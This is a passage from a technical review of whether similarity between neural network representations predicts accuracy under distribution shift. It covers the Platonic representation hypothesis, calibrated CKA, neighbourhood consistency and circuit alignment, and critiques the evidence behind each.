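Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the idea to early 2023, when researchers knew that larger networks with more training data did better at many tasks but didn't know why. Huh and colleagues published the idea in a position paper, much of which collects earlier findings. In 2015, for instance, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a small trained connecting layer. The combined network still performed well, even though one had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places.

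### Why better models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Each task a representation must support rules out some candidates, so few representations work well for many tasks. Larger networks can get closer to the best possible representation, so two large networks are more likely to end up near it than two small ones. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency grows with size. That would keep large networks from using their extra capacity to fit the same data in unrelated ways.

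They also derive what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. The world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one image and one description, with no information lost in either. A network learns by contrastive learning, which means that it learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. For the best possible network f of this kind, the inner product of two representations is

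f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The probabilities are the same for images and descriptions, so an ideal image network and an ideal language network have the same table of inner products, up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, and their CKA is 1.

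However, the probabilities in this formula come from the training data. In the earlier example, 95% of the cows stood on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. With the animal and the background as the two observations, cow and grass have a pointwise mutual information of log(0.475/0.25) = 0.64, and cow and sand have log(0.025/0.25) = −2.30. All ideal learners trained on this data would represent cows as close to grass, so they would agree perfectly while sharing the same shortcut.

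Huh and colleagues would answer that sufficiently large and diverse training data approach reality, which includes cows standing on sand. But they expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them. They also limit the argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, and they accept that shortcuts may work for special-purpose systems, which would include a classifier that only reads chest X-rays.

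### The experiment with 78 image models

To test for convergence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained on large collections of photographs by several methods. The other 61 were ResNets, an older type of convolutional network. One ResNet was untrained, with random weights, and the rest were trained on dozens of datasets, many of them made up of synthetic images.

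They measured neighbour overlap as the share of each photograph's 10 neighbours that two models had in common, using 1,000 photographs of places. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance (10 out of 999).

Huh and colleagues measured competence with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 classification tasks covering everyday photographs, specialised images and structured images. For each task, they trained a linear probe on each model's representation. They counted a task as solved if the model's accuracy was at least 80% of the best accuracy among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the similarity within each group.

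Huh and colleagues report that image models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

A second experiment compared image models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the images. The overlap reached 0.16, about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

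The trend also depended on how they measured similarity. When they first used CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also compares how far apart two models place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Among the 78 image models, though, most of the measures they tried correlated strongly with one another.

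### Why agreement does not imply accuracy

The experiment supports the claim that good models agree. That does not imply that models that agree are good, which is what a hospital without labels would need to know.

Suppose a pool contains four accurate models and six that rely on the same shortcut. Two accurate models have a similarity of 0.6, two shortcut models have a similarity of 0.5, and a mixed pair has a similarity of 0.2. The good models are more alike than the bad ones, as Huh and colleagues found. But an accurate model's average similarity to the other nine is (3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2)/9 = 0.33, while a shortcut model's is (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2)/9 = 0.37. Ranking the pool by average similarity would therefore put all six shortcut models above the four accurate ones.

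The converse, that similar models are good, holds if bad models have little in common. The pool of 78 models probably favoured that result, because its weaker members are likely to include many of the networks trained on different synthetic datasets, which would make them less alike. Models that a hospital might choose between would more often have been trained on the same few public collections of X-rays and could share the faults of those collections.

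Huh and colleagues also used labels to group models of similar competence, then compared each model with others in its group. This grouping is impossible when competence is unknown. The linear probes were trained on labelled examples of each new task, so they show whether a representation contains useful information, but an existing classifier may not use it. For example, if a model represents both an animal's shape and the background, a new probe could classify perfectly while the original classifier fails because it relies on the background.

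### Whether similarity carries over to other data

Researchers can compute similarity on the old data or on the new data, and it matters whether the results agree. In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) compared models using inputs from a shifted distribution or from only one class of the training data. The similarity between two models changed, but relative comparisons, such as whether model A is closer to model B than model C is, changed little for what they call reasonable datasets. Klabunde and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey, possibly from the same experiments. Shifted inputs significantly affected CKA and Procrustes scores, but in-distribution and OOD similarity correlated.

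Brown and colleagues see this robustness as a point in favour of similarity measures, but it can also be a drawback when predicting accuracy after a shift. If the order of the similarities hardly changes while the order of the accuracies does, similarity cannot track accuracy. The hospital would then learn little from its own X-rays that it could not have learned from the old ones.

A larger study, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025), shows how much the stability depends on the data and the models. It compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. The study excluded models trained on specialised or synthetic images, which removed the kind of weak model that was common in the pool of 78. For each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, then correlated these scores between every two datasets.

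The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. At that mean, the similarities on one dataset account for about 57% of the variance in the similarities on another. So pairs largely keep their relative order across datasets, but their similarity scores change. The scores changed least for pairs with very high or very low average similarity, and most for pairs in the middle.

How similar models were to each other on two medical datasets, one of retina photographs and one of tissue images, was inconsistent with how similar they were on almost every other dataset. The same was true of a dataset of aircraft. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to the unusual visual structure of these datasets. A developer who finds that two models are similar on everyday photographs therefore learns less about their similarity on medical images than the average correlation suggests.

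The training objective had the largest effect on consistency. The pool contained 30 supervised models, which learn from class labels; 14 image-text models, which learn to match images with captions; and 20 self-supervised models, which learn from images alone, for instance by matching two altered versions of a picture. Similarities between self-supervised models were the most consistent, and those between a supervised model and an image-text model were the least. Image-text models were the most similar to each other, but their similarities were not the most consistent.

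To check whether architecture or size caused the difference, Ciernik and colleagues picked a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives. All six models, including the supervised and image-text ones, had more consistent similarities with the self-supervised models than with the other two groups. They suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, which may be missing from a new dataset. A less interesting explanation they mention is that the layer they used for self-supervised models may be further from the final task.

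Ciernik and colleagues also compared two versions of each of four convolutional architectures, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes and the other only on photographs of places. The versions trained on the narrower set, places, had the more consistent similarities, which fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis. Ciernik and colleagues point out that these models may have converged on a specialised solution rather than a general representation of reality. Four architectures are a small sample, but the result shows that consistent agreement need not come from broad competence.

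### Similarity and accuracy on different kinds of images

Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether similar models have similar accuracy. For every pair of models and every dataset, they compared CKA with the absolute difference in the accuracy of linear probes. If similar models perform alike, this correlation should be strongly negative. The result depended on the kind of dataset:

| Kind of dataset | Examples | Link between similarity and similar accuracy |
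| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday images from many domains | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | varies widely; weakest of all for ImageNet |
| Everyday images from one domain | Flowers, pets | strong, except for house numbers (SVHN) |
| Specialised images | Tissue, retinas, satellite photographs | consistently weak |
| Structured images | Textures, facial expressions | strong, but only three datasets |

On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models can classify varied photographs with informative backgrounds accurately in several ways, whereas only a few features distinguish one species of flower from another. They conclude that whether the Platonic hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

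The strong results help someone who already has a good reference model. On the flower dataset, a model that resembles an accurate one is probably accurate too. But medical images belong to the specialised group, where the link was weak, so the hospital could not rely on similarity to judge a model, even with a good reference.

### Which measures still show convergence

CKA overestimates similarity when models are wide and inputs are few. More capable models tend to be wider, so some of their apparent convergence could be an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies depth as a second source of inflation. Researchers who do not know which layers correspond often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did for images and text. Two 12-layer models have 144 such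 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144, so deeper models look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance produces:

1. They compute the similarity s between two models, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and use the same shuffle for all its layers.
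3. They repeat the whole computation on the shuffled data, search included, at least 200 times.
4. They take as the threshold τ a value that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time.

The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the raw score and τ is the threshold, or zero if s is below τ. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a perfect score stays at 1. The method needs no labels and works for any similarity measure.

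They applied it to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one image model, following the set-up of Huh and colleagues with 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated with the language models' capability, which they ranked by how well each model predicts text. The Procrustes result comes from only 48 of the pairs.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
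| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration barely changed the trend for neighbour overlap, whose chance level, here 10/1,023, does not depend on width. The correlations for the global measures fell by about half or more. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so the part of its trend that calibration removed probably came from the search over layers. Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA does not increase systematically with model size, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the dispute is about whether this similarity grows as models improve.

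When Gröger and colleagues used a kernel so narrow that only very close inputs counted, CKA showed no similarity beyond chance for most pairs of models. This suggests that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how close together they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. They found the same pattern for video and text when the video model was large enough.

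They did not repeat the experiment with 78 image models, but that experiment used neighbour overlap, so width is unlikely to explain its result. Their results favour using neighbour overlap or a calibrated score, particularly when the models differ in size. However, they measured capability by how well models predicted ordinary text and did not test accuracy after a distribution shift.

### What the models have in common

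Other recent work also suggests that the convergence is limited. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compares image networks by their tables of distances between 1,854 pictures of objects. Correlations between the tables were typically 0.2 to 0.5, after a correction for variance that they share for statistical reasons. The tables became much more alike once the researchers fitted each network's features to human judgements of which object in a set is the odd one out. Similarity can thus come from a shared final training target, so a high score between two models fine-tuned on the same labels is weaker evidence than one between models that never had a common target.

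*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence in terms of a probability distribution over events in the world. The 2026 paper objects that representations cannot converge to such a distribution, because it is not a representation.

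*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that matters more in practice, based on the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state occurs in response to two things that usually appear together, the correlation alone does not show which of them the state represents. The paper argues that covariance-based measures cannot solve this problem, and that the Platonic hypothesis therefore risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

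For the cow and camel models too, more photographs of cows on grass would make the similarity score more precise without showing whether the models represent the animal or its background. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends a more active, task-based analysis, which here could mean showing both models a cow on sand and checking whether they still label it "cow".

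## Agreement about single images

A high similarity score for a whole dataset can hide images on which the models differ a lot. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. On the 10,000 test images, the two networks in a pair had an average CKA of 0.925 at the last hidden layer. A measure designed for single inputs also averaged 0.925, but about 710 images scored below 0.85.

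The measure, pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), compares single rows of the tables of inner products that CKA uses. It is the cosine of the angle between the two models' rows for input i:

PNKA(i) = Kᵢ·Lᵢ / (‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖),

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the i-th rows of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. PNKA has the same invariances as CKA. Images with a high PNKA also had more nearest neighbours in common.

The networks were more likely to disagree about the labels of low-scoring images and to misclassify them. Part of this link is unavoidable, because when two models give an image different labels, at least one of them is wrong.

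Kolling and colleagues then altered a tenth of the test images by blurring them, warping them, or making adversarial changes, which are computed to make a network fail. The altered images scored lower than the rest. This is unsurprising for the adversarial images, since the researchers computed those changes against one of the two networks. The results for the blurred and warped images suggest that models agree less about unfamiliar images. However, if all of a hospital's X-rays come from an unfamiliar scanner, they may all score lower, and the hospital still needs to know which ones the model gets wrong.

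### Neighbours that several models share

In *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a score for networks that learn from unlabelled images. They call an input's representation reliable if classifiers that use it for various later tasks are accurate on that input. They designed the score to estimate this reliability without knowing the tasks or having their labels.

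Researchers often train several copies of an ordinary classifier with different seeds and treat disagreement between their predictions as uncertainty. This does not work for raw representations, because two models' representations may differ only by a rotation. Park and colleagues prove that the models' vectors for an image can differ by any amount while the best classifiers built on them agree exactly.

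They therefore compare which other inputs lie close to the image. Suppose M models all place an input x within a distance ε of the same reference input r. Then the variance of the M classifiers' predictions for x is at most

(√2 · L · ε + σ)²,

where σ² is the variance of their predictions for r, and L limits how fast a classifier's output can change with distance. In other words, if the classifiers agree about r and every model places x very close to r, they must also nearly agree about x.

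The theorem limits how much the classifiers can disagree, but they can still all be wrong, for instance if every model represents the background instead of the animal.

Without labels, one cannot tell which reference inputs are reliable. Park and colleagues assume that an input with many shared neighbours is more likely to have a reliable one among them. Their score, neighbourhood consistency, adds up the overlap for all pairs of models:

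NC(x) = (1/M²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Jaccardᵢⱼ(x),

where Jaccardᵢⱼ(x) is the Jaccard score for x's k nearest neighbours in models i and j. A larger k makes it more likely that a reliable neighbour is included, but it also brings in inputs that are further away. The best results came with k around 100, from a reference set of 5,000 images.

### How well consistency predicted accuracy

To test the score, Park and colleagues trained ten copies of each network with different seeds, using three self-supervised methods and two sizes of ResNet. They then trained linear probes to distinguish every pair of classes in a labelled dataset.

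They measured accuracy on each image with the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and two other classes 0.2 and 0.1, its Brier score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If it gives the true class 0.1 and the others 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 1.34. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Unlike a count of errors, the Brier score distinguishes confident mistakes from less confident ones.

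When the networks and the probes learned from the same dataset, Kendall's correlation between consistency and accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. When the networks learned from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the probes learned from one of three other datasets, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.16. The length of an image's representation vector, which needs no comparison between models, predicted accuracy better than consistency did in 7 of the 18 settings. Park and colleagues suggest that vector length does well because it is good at identifying unfamiliar images, which are more likely to have unreliable representations. Neighbourhood consistency has the advantage that its correlation with accuracy was positive in every setting, while those of the alternatives were sometimes negative.

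Park and colleagues also used the score to choose between models. For each image, they ranked the three training methods by the consistency of each method's ten copies and compared this ranking with the ranking by accuracy. Kendall's correlation was 0.31 to 0.51, so the more consistent of two methods was also the more accurate one about 65 to 75% of the time. But the raw variance of the representations, which they prove is unreliable in general, did better for the smaller ResNet, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.73. They suggest that arbitrary rotations affect networks of the same architecture about equally, so the effect cancels out in a ranking.

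Training ten copies takes a lot of computation, and a hospital that receives a finished model usually cannot do it. An extended version of the paper instead makes ten copies of a single model by adding random noise to its weights, then compares their neighbours. It sets the amount of noise without labels, by choosing the level at which the scores vary most between images. The correlations with accuracy were similar, at 0.12 to 0.32 on the original dataset and 0.04 to 0.18 on others.

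### Comparing CLIP with two other models

Copies of a model that differ only in their seed have the same training data and may share its faults. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models trained in different ways. Its main experiments use CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and a vision transformer trained on the labeled images of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet.

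For each image, they find the 50 nearest neighbours in each model among the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images. One model serves as the anchor, and the score is the average share of its neighbours that the other models also select:

NA(x) = (1/(M − 1)) Σₘ |N₀(x) ∩ Nₘ(x)| / k.

N₀(x) is the anchor's set of neighbours, Nₘ(x) is the set for comparison model m, M is the number of models including the anchor, and k is 50. If CLIP is the anchor and shares 20 of its 50 neighbours with DINOv2 and 30 with the supervised transformer, the score is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. Agreement between DINOv2 and the supervised transformer does not affect the score, so if those two have identical neighbours and CLIP shares none of them, the score is still 0.

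Two models can agree about what an image shows and still have a low score. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. If each model chose 50 images at random from the correct class, they would share only about two, for a score of 0.04, even though every neighbour had the correct label.

Ma and colleagues compared agreement with accuracy in a sample of 10,000 images, using a linear probe for each of the three models. All three probes were right for 68.3% of the images with an agreement score of at least 0.40, compared with 24.1% of those with a score below 0.10. The difference is large, but these figures cover only the two ends of the scale. At least one probe was wrong for almost a third of the high-agreement images.

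### Estimating agreement from one model

Measuring the score for a new image requires running all the models and searching the reference set in each. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the predictor, to estimate it from the anchor's representation alone. With CLIP as the anchor, the predictor works as follows:

1. It takes CLIP's representation of the image, 512 numbers scaled to unit length.
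2. It passes them through a first layer and two residual blocks, which are pairs of layers whose output is added to their input.
3. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 as its estimate of the agreement score.

The predictor was trained to reduce its squared error against the measured scores of the ImageNet training images, with each image excluded from its own neighbours. Training left the three large models unchanged and required no class labels.

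On ImageNet test images, the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured agreement was 0.71 to 0.75, depending on which of the three models was the anchor. Agreement therefore varies systematically with the image, and one model's representation contains much of the information needed to estimate it. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP's representation to estimate agreement among three models other than CLIP (DINOv2, the supervised transformer and a third model), the correlation was still 0.578.

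Once the representations were available, the estimate also took less time to compute, at 5.3 milliseconds per image compared with 20.5 for the faster of two methods that measure agreement directly.

The predictor did less well on other kinds of images. Without retraining, its correlation with measured agreement ranged from 0.405 to 0.661 on nine other datasets, and was 0.512 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. When Ma and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet images, the correlation was 0.726 at the lowest of five noise levels, stayed about the same up to the third, and then fell to 0.650 at the fourth and 0.394 at the fifth. They suggest that heavy noise makes the images too different from those the predictor learned from. The estimate could therefore become unreliable after a large shift, which is when a hospital would need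 it most. Measuring agreement directly would avoid this problem.

### Disagreement and classification risk

These correlations all compare estimated with measured agreement, and neither quantity shows whether a classifier is right. Ma and colleagues separately tested whether agreement is related to a classifier's errors. For each of the nine other datasets, they trained a linear probe on CLIP's representations and computed its Brier score, which they call the Brier risk, for every image. They then calculated Kendall's correlation between this risk and disagreement (1 minus the agreement score). The table gives the results for measured disagreement next to the predictor's results on the same datasets.

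| Dataset | Classes | Estimated and measured agreement (Pearson) | Measured disagreement and Brier risk (Kendall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food101 | Dishes | 0.585 | 0.32 |
| Aircraft | Types of aircraft | 0.661 | 0.24 |
| Caltech101 | Objects | 0.656 | 0.20 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 0.597 | 0.20 |
| UCF101 | Human actions | 0.637 | 0.18 |
| DTD | Textures | 0.587 | 0.16 |
| Pets | Breeds of cats and dogs | 0.499 | 0.16 |
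| Cars | Types of cars | 0.425 | 0.09 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 0.405 | 0.09 |

The link between disagreement and risk was positive on every dataset but weak, with a mean of 0.18. Leaving ties aside, if two images are picked at random, the one with more disagreement also has the higher risk about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 66% for Food101 and 55% for Cars and EuroSAT. The reference images may partly explain the low values. They came from ImageNet for all nine datasets, so the neighbours of a satellite image were mostly ordinary photographs, which may carry little information about land use.

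With such a correlation, the disagreement score could help to decide which images to check first, but it could not show that the remaining ones are safe. As a rough example, suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and a radiologist has time to check 100. Checking at random would find 10 of the errors on average. If disagreement and risk follow a joint normal distribution and the 100 errors are the X-rays with the highest risk, checking those with the most disagreement would find about 15 errors at a correlation of 0.09, 21 at 0.18 and 31 at 0.32. Even at 0.32, the radiologist would miss more than two thirds of the errors.

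The predictor's estimates correlated slightly better with risk than the measured scores it was trained to reproduce. Their mean correlation was 0.21, with 0.40 for Food101 and 0.08 for EuroSAT. Ma and colleagues suggest that training filters out some of the noise in the measured scores. Another possible reason is that the predictor and the probe both use CLIP's representation. An image that is hard to place in that representation may get both a high disagreement estimate from the predictor and a low-confidence classification from the probe. In that case, the probe's confidence might be just as good a warning, but Ma and colleagues compare estimated disagreement only with measured disagreement.

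The test also gives little evidence about a fixed classifier after a distribution shift. Ma and colleagues trained each probe on labelled training images from the same dataset they then tested it on, so the shift affected the predictor and the reference images, which came from ImageNet, but not the classifier. Park and colleagues also trained their probes on labelled images from each new dataset. Ma and colleagues could have tested an unchanged ImageNet classifier on ImageNet-R and the noisy ImageNet images, which have labels, but for those images they report only how well the predictor estimates agreement.

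## Comparing one model's representations across domains

The scores described so far compare different models or several copies of one model. A developer with a single model can instead compare how it represents data from different domains, such as photographs and drawings, or X-rays from two hospitals. The idea is that if a model represents cows similarly in photographs and drawings, it relies on features that don't depend on style, and should therefore perform better on a style it wasn't trained on.

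*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 48 image classifiers. Its main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and people. The classifiers combine four architectures (a multilayer perceptron, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer), three regularisation settings and four training objectives. One objective, ERM, minimises the average error. The other three (IRM, CORAL and DANN) also push a model to treat its training domains alike.

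Banerjee and colleagues used each domain in turn as the OOD test and the other three as training data. When sketches were the test, for example, they computed a similarity score for each pair of training domains (photographs and paintings, photographs and cartoons, paintings and cartoons) and averaged the three. They then correlated the 48 averages with the models' accuracy on sketches. They repeated the analysis on Office-Home, which has four domains and 65 classes of everyday objects, and DomainNet, which has six domains and 345 classes. The table gives Spearman's correlations. The circuit alignment score is the paper's own measure, and source validation accuracy is the accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

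| Score | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit alignment score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Source validation accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

All three representational measures did worse than validation accuracy, which any developer with labelled training data already has. CKA's result on PACS was 0.81 when the test domain was photographs, but between 0.45 and 0.58 for the other three domains.

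### What the baselines measured

None of these scores use data from the test domain. They measure how consistently a model represents its training domains, so a developer would get the same score for any new domain. A hospital with thousands of its own unlabelled X-rays would rather compare those with the original training images, but this experiment does not test that comparison.

It is also unclear what CKA, SVCCA and RSA compared. These measures need paired inputs, but a photograph of a dog in PACS has no matching sketch, and Banerjee and colleagues do not explain how they paired the images. According to their main text, these baselines used numerical summaries of each model's circuits (the subgraphs described below), but according to the appendix, they used the activations of the last hidden layer.

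The CKA values conflict with three other measures of overlap in the same paper. Averaged over the models, CKA was lowest for photographs and paintings, at 0.65, and higher for photographs and sketches, at 0.77. The other three measures rank photographs and paintings as the closest pair of domains and photographs and sketches as the furthest apart. Pairing images arbitrarily could produce the CKA order, as could a small sample, since the version of CKA described in the paper lacks the correction for small numbers of inputs. The correlation of 0.58 is therefore weak evidence about what CKA could do with properly paired data.

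### How the circuit alignment score works

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, here the recognition of one class. Banerjee and colleagues compare a model's circuits in two domains as follows:

1. They start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and freeze its weights. They insert small trainable modules, called adapters, at three points in its later layers, then train the adapters and a new output layer on the training domains.
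2. For each class and domain, they set one adapter neuron at a time to zero and measure how much the model's output for the correct class changes on average. They keep the neurons with the largest effects in each layer (30 per layer for PACS). For the vision transformer, they do the same with attention heads.
3. They set each of these neurons to zero again and record how the selected neurons in the next adapter respond. If the change exceeds a threshold, they draw a connection between the two neurons. The result is one graph per class and domain.
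4. They compare every class's graph in one domain with every class's graph in the other. Their default comparison, the treelet kernel, counts small branching patterns that two graphs share and is scaled so that identical graphs score 1.
5. They average the similarities between graphs of the same class and subtract the average similarity between graphs of different classes.

If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between class i's circuit in the first domain and class j's circuit in the second, and c is the number of classes, then

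CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ.

Suppose a model's cow circuits in photographs and drawings have a similarity of 0.7 and its camel circuits 0.6, while the two cross-class comparisons give 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the same-class average minus the cross-class average, 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, close to the average score of 0.38 on PACS. Without the subtraction, a model that used one circuit for both animals would look perfectly consistent across domains. With it, the model would score 0, because its same-class and cross-class similarities would both be 1.

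Small samples can change which neurons are selected, so Banerjee and colleagues also extracted circuits from different subsets of the same domain. On PACS, these circuits differed by 0.10 on average (1 minus their similarity), compared with 0.50 for circuits from different domains. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain most of the difference between domains. In another test, they generated images whose style changed gradually from painting to photograph. For all four architectures, the similarity score between the original paintings and the generated images fell steadily as the style changed.

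The method needs labelled images from at least two domains, both to train the adapters and to find the circuits, although the abstract describes it as predicting generalisation from a model's weights alone. The adapters also change the model, so a hospital could not use the method to score a finished classifier without modifying it.

### How much of the lead comes from circuits

Banerjee and colleagues kept 30 neurons per layer for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet. The correlation with OOD accuracy peaked at each of these values, which suggests that they used the test domains' labels to choose them. With 30 neurons, the correlation on Office-Home would have been 0.78 instead of 0.82. With 40 neurons, the correlation on DomainNet would have been 0.70 instead of 0.79. These lower correlations are still well above CKA's.

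The choice of graph kernel made a larger difference. A random-walk kernel, which counts the paths two graphs share, gave correlations of 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64 on the three benchmarks, only 0.01 to 0.02 above source validation accuracy. A third kernel, based on optimal transport, gave intermediate correlations of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.74. So the clear lead over validation accuracy depends on the kernel.

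Some of the paper's reported numbers are inconsistent. The six DomainNet results range from 0.68 to 0.84 and average 0.76, but the paper reports an average of 0.79. For three of the four PACS domains, it gives two values that differ by up to 0.05.

The score also uses class labels, which CKA, SVCCA and RSA don't use. A baseline could use labels without circuits, for instance by checking whether a model's average representation of photographed cows is closer to that of drawn cows than to that of drawn camels. The comparison includes no such baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the circuits rather than the labels.

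The score ranked models well within each training objective, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, so differences between objectives can't fully explain its link to accuracy. They may explain part of it. ERM models had low scores and low accuracy, IRM models had high scores and high accuracy, and CORAL and DANN models fell in between. Since IRM, CORAL and DANN all discourage differences between the training domains, any measure of such differences might separate them from ERM. The models within each objective also differed in architecture and regularisation, which makes them easier to rank than BERT models that differ only in their seed. Banerjee and colleagues expect the score to need far more domains to tell apart two ERM models that differ only in their starting weights.

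Circuit alignment was slightly better than validation accuracy for choosing a model when the test domain was cartoons, the only domain for which the paper reports this comparison. The best models were among the top 5 by circuit alignment, the top 7 by validation accuracy, and the top 18 by ATC, which estimates accuracy from a model's confidence on unlabelled target images.

### The impossibility argument

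Banerjee and colleagues claim that activation-based measures are bound to fail, and support this with a theorem. The proof starts from one model and constructs a second that routes its computation through other neurons but produces the same activations in the last hidden layer for all training data. Any measure that uses only those activations gives the two models the same score, although their circuits differ. Banerjee and colleagues call the second model non-robust because of this difference.

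The theorem depends heavily on that definition. If the two models had the same final activations on every possible input, and the same output layer, they would make the same predictions and have the same accuracy after any shift. A measure that gave them different scores would be detecting a difference that doesn't affect accuracy. The theorem shows that activation-based measures can miss differences between circuits, but accuracy differs only if the activations also differ on the new data.

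In the example with cows and camels, if every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the neuron for the animal's shape and the neuron for the background always have the same value on the training images. The two models then represent every training image identically, so no comparison of these representations can show that one model will fail when a cow stands on sand.

But the circuit alignment score may not reveal the problem either. It checks whether a model uses the same circuit in photographs and in drawings. If the drawn cows also stand on grass, a model that relies on the background uses the same circuit in both, and can score as well as one that relies on shape. The score can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut changes between the training domains.

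The proof also covers only the last hidden layer, so it does not apply to measures that combine several layers, such as AD-CKA. Rerouting a computation changes what happens in earlier layers, and a measure applied there could detect some of the changes.

Two further theorems concern how a score should combine similarities between classes. One requires the score to distinguish same-class from cross-class pairs, and the other requires it not to rise when same-class similarity falls and cross-class similarity grows. Both requirements are reasonable, but neither is specific to circuits, since one could build the same table of class similarities from activations.

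### From circuit scores to accuracy

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking by circuit score becomes reliable as the number of domains grows. Suppose that, averaged over all possible domains, one model scores higher than another by m, and that this gap has a standard deviation of σ between domains. With M randomly drawn domains, the probability of ranking the two models in the wrong order is at most

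σ² / (M m²).

If σ equals m, the upper bound on this probability is one third with three domains and 5% with 20. PACS and Office-Home each provide three training domains per test, and DomainNet provides five. None of these sets of training domains is a random sample of all the domains where a model might be used.

The theorem is about the order of the circuit scores. To connect that order to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher average OOD accuracy than another also has a higher average circuit score. They acknowledge that they do not prove this, and cite the correlations on the three benchmarks as evidence. They also acknowledge that the assumption holds only approximately, with most errors between models of similar accuracy. Where it fails, adding more domains would make the ranking by circuit score more precise but would not correct it.

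For theoretical support, they consider an extreme case and argue that a model with perfect accuracy in every domain must have circuits that are similar across domains and distinct between classes. The argument requires that some inputs of each class could occur in either domain, which is doubtful for photographs and sketches. It also doesn't establish that a model with such circuits is accurate, and the model that relies on grass is a counterexample.

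### Warning signs in the training data

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for properties of a model's representations that can be measured on in-distribution data alone and that predict how well the model will do in other domains. For each class, they treat the last hidden layer's representations of its images as a cloud of points and measure the cloud's shape.

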